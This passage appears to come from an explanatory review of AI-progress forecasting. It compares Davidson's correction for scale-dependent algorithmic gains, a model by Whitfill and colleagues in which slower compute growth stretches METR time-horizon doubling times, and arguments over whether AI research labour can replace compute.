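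Growth rates are proportional to the logarithms of these gains, so the correction lowers r by about a quarter. An uncorrected r of 1.2 would fall to about 0.9, below the threshold of 1, and the forecast would change from accelerating to slowing progress. An uncorrected r of 1.5 would stay above the threshold.

Davidson nevertheless expects the correction to be small in practice, guessing that companies compare algorithms every few months. If training compute triples in a year, it grows by only about 32% in three months, too little to inflate the result much. Frequent comparisons also update the baseline. Once mixture of experts is part of the old method, its growing advantage over dense models no longer counts as new progress.

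The argument depends on how companies actually measure progress, and Davidson asks them to publish the data. Frequent comparisons also can't establish whether researchers would keep finding new algorithms without larger training runs, because some improvements don't show up in small tests.

### If compute growth slows

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, reach a very different conclusion about progress with little new compute. They assume that algorithmic efficiency, A, improves according to

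dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) E^λ

where E is the compute for experiments, λ sets how much experiments help, and β sets how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Over time, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E. If the compute for experiments stops growing, the growth rate of efficiency falls towards zero.

Whitfill and colleagues combine this with the observation that compute and METR's time horizon both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025, and derive that the horizon's growth rate must be proportional to compute's. The horizon had been doubling every seven months, so halving the growth rate of compute would stretch the doubling time to 14 months.

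The researchers checked part of their theoretical model on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family the training methods were nearly the same, and ten times the compute gave a horizon about 2.8 times as long. The relationship was close to a straight line on logarithmic scales, though it flattened slightly for the largest models. They call the evidence consistent with their theory but not decisive.

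They then applied the model to OpenAI's own spending projections, in which compute growth slows after about 2028. An AI that completes month-long tasks half the time would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Longer tasks and higher reliability requirements bring longer delays because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown.

Epoch AI found that the time horizon began growing faster when reasoning models arrived, so the dates are already less useful than the general relationship. A change in how developers trained and used models therefore undermined one of the two observations behind the derivation.

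### Whether research labour can replace compute

Whitfill and Davidson disagree mainly about research labour. Whitfill and colleagues' basic model includes compute as the only input to research, which rules out a software intelligence explosion. They acknowledge that this assumption is disputable and also try a version with human researchers, in which halving compute growth slows the horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%. But that version assumes that the research staff keeps growing 1.6-fold a year and leaves out the possibility that AI systems add a rapidly growing amount of labour.

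In the same version, the estimates for OpenAI are 0.95 for λ/β and 0.67 for labour's share of the research input. With compute fixed, efficiency would grow at 0.95 × 0.67, or about 0.64, times the growth rate of labour. Progress would accelerate, as an explosion requires, only if each doubling of efficiency at least roughly tripled research labour. Both estimates are uncertain, and Davidson's correction for scale-dependent gains could raise the requirement.

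In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) concludes from METR's November 2026 assessment of AI research at Anthropic that additional labour had already about doubled the pace of progress, without compute becoming a bottleneck. A moderate rise in AI ability had also brought a large rise in research labour. Davidson counts this as evidence against the view that compute tightly limits progress, but still thinks a bottleneck could appear later.

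The speed-up may have another cause. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a thread still active in late 2026, the blogger nostalgebraist points out that progress roughly doubled in speed at OpenAI in 2024 and at Anthropic in late 2025. Nobody attributed OpenAI's acceleration to AI agents, which were not yet good enough, so nostalgebraist asks whether Anthropic's was the same gain from large-scale reinforcement learning, arriving later. If so, Anthropic's acceleration is weaker evidence of how well AI labour can replace compute, and a good example of a change in training methods reaching companies at different times.

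Better measurements could help separate these explanations. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies report how much of their AI research is done by AI, how well they oversee its actions, and how they allocate their compute. If efficiency kept accelerating at a company whose compute for experiments had stopped growing, Whitfill and colleagues' basic model would be wrong, and a forecast based on compute would miss the acceleration.
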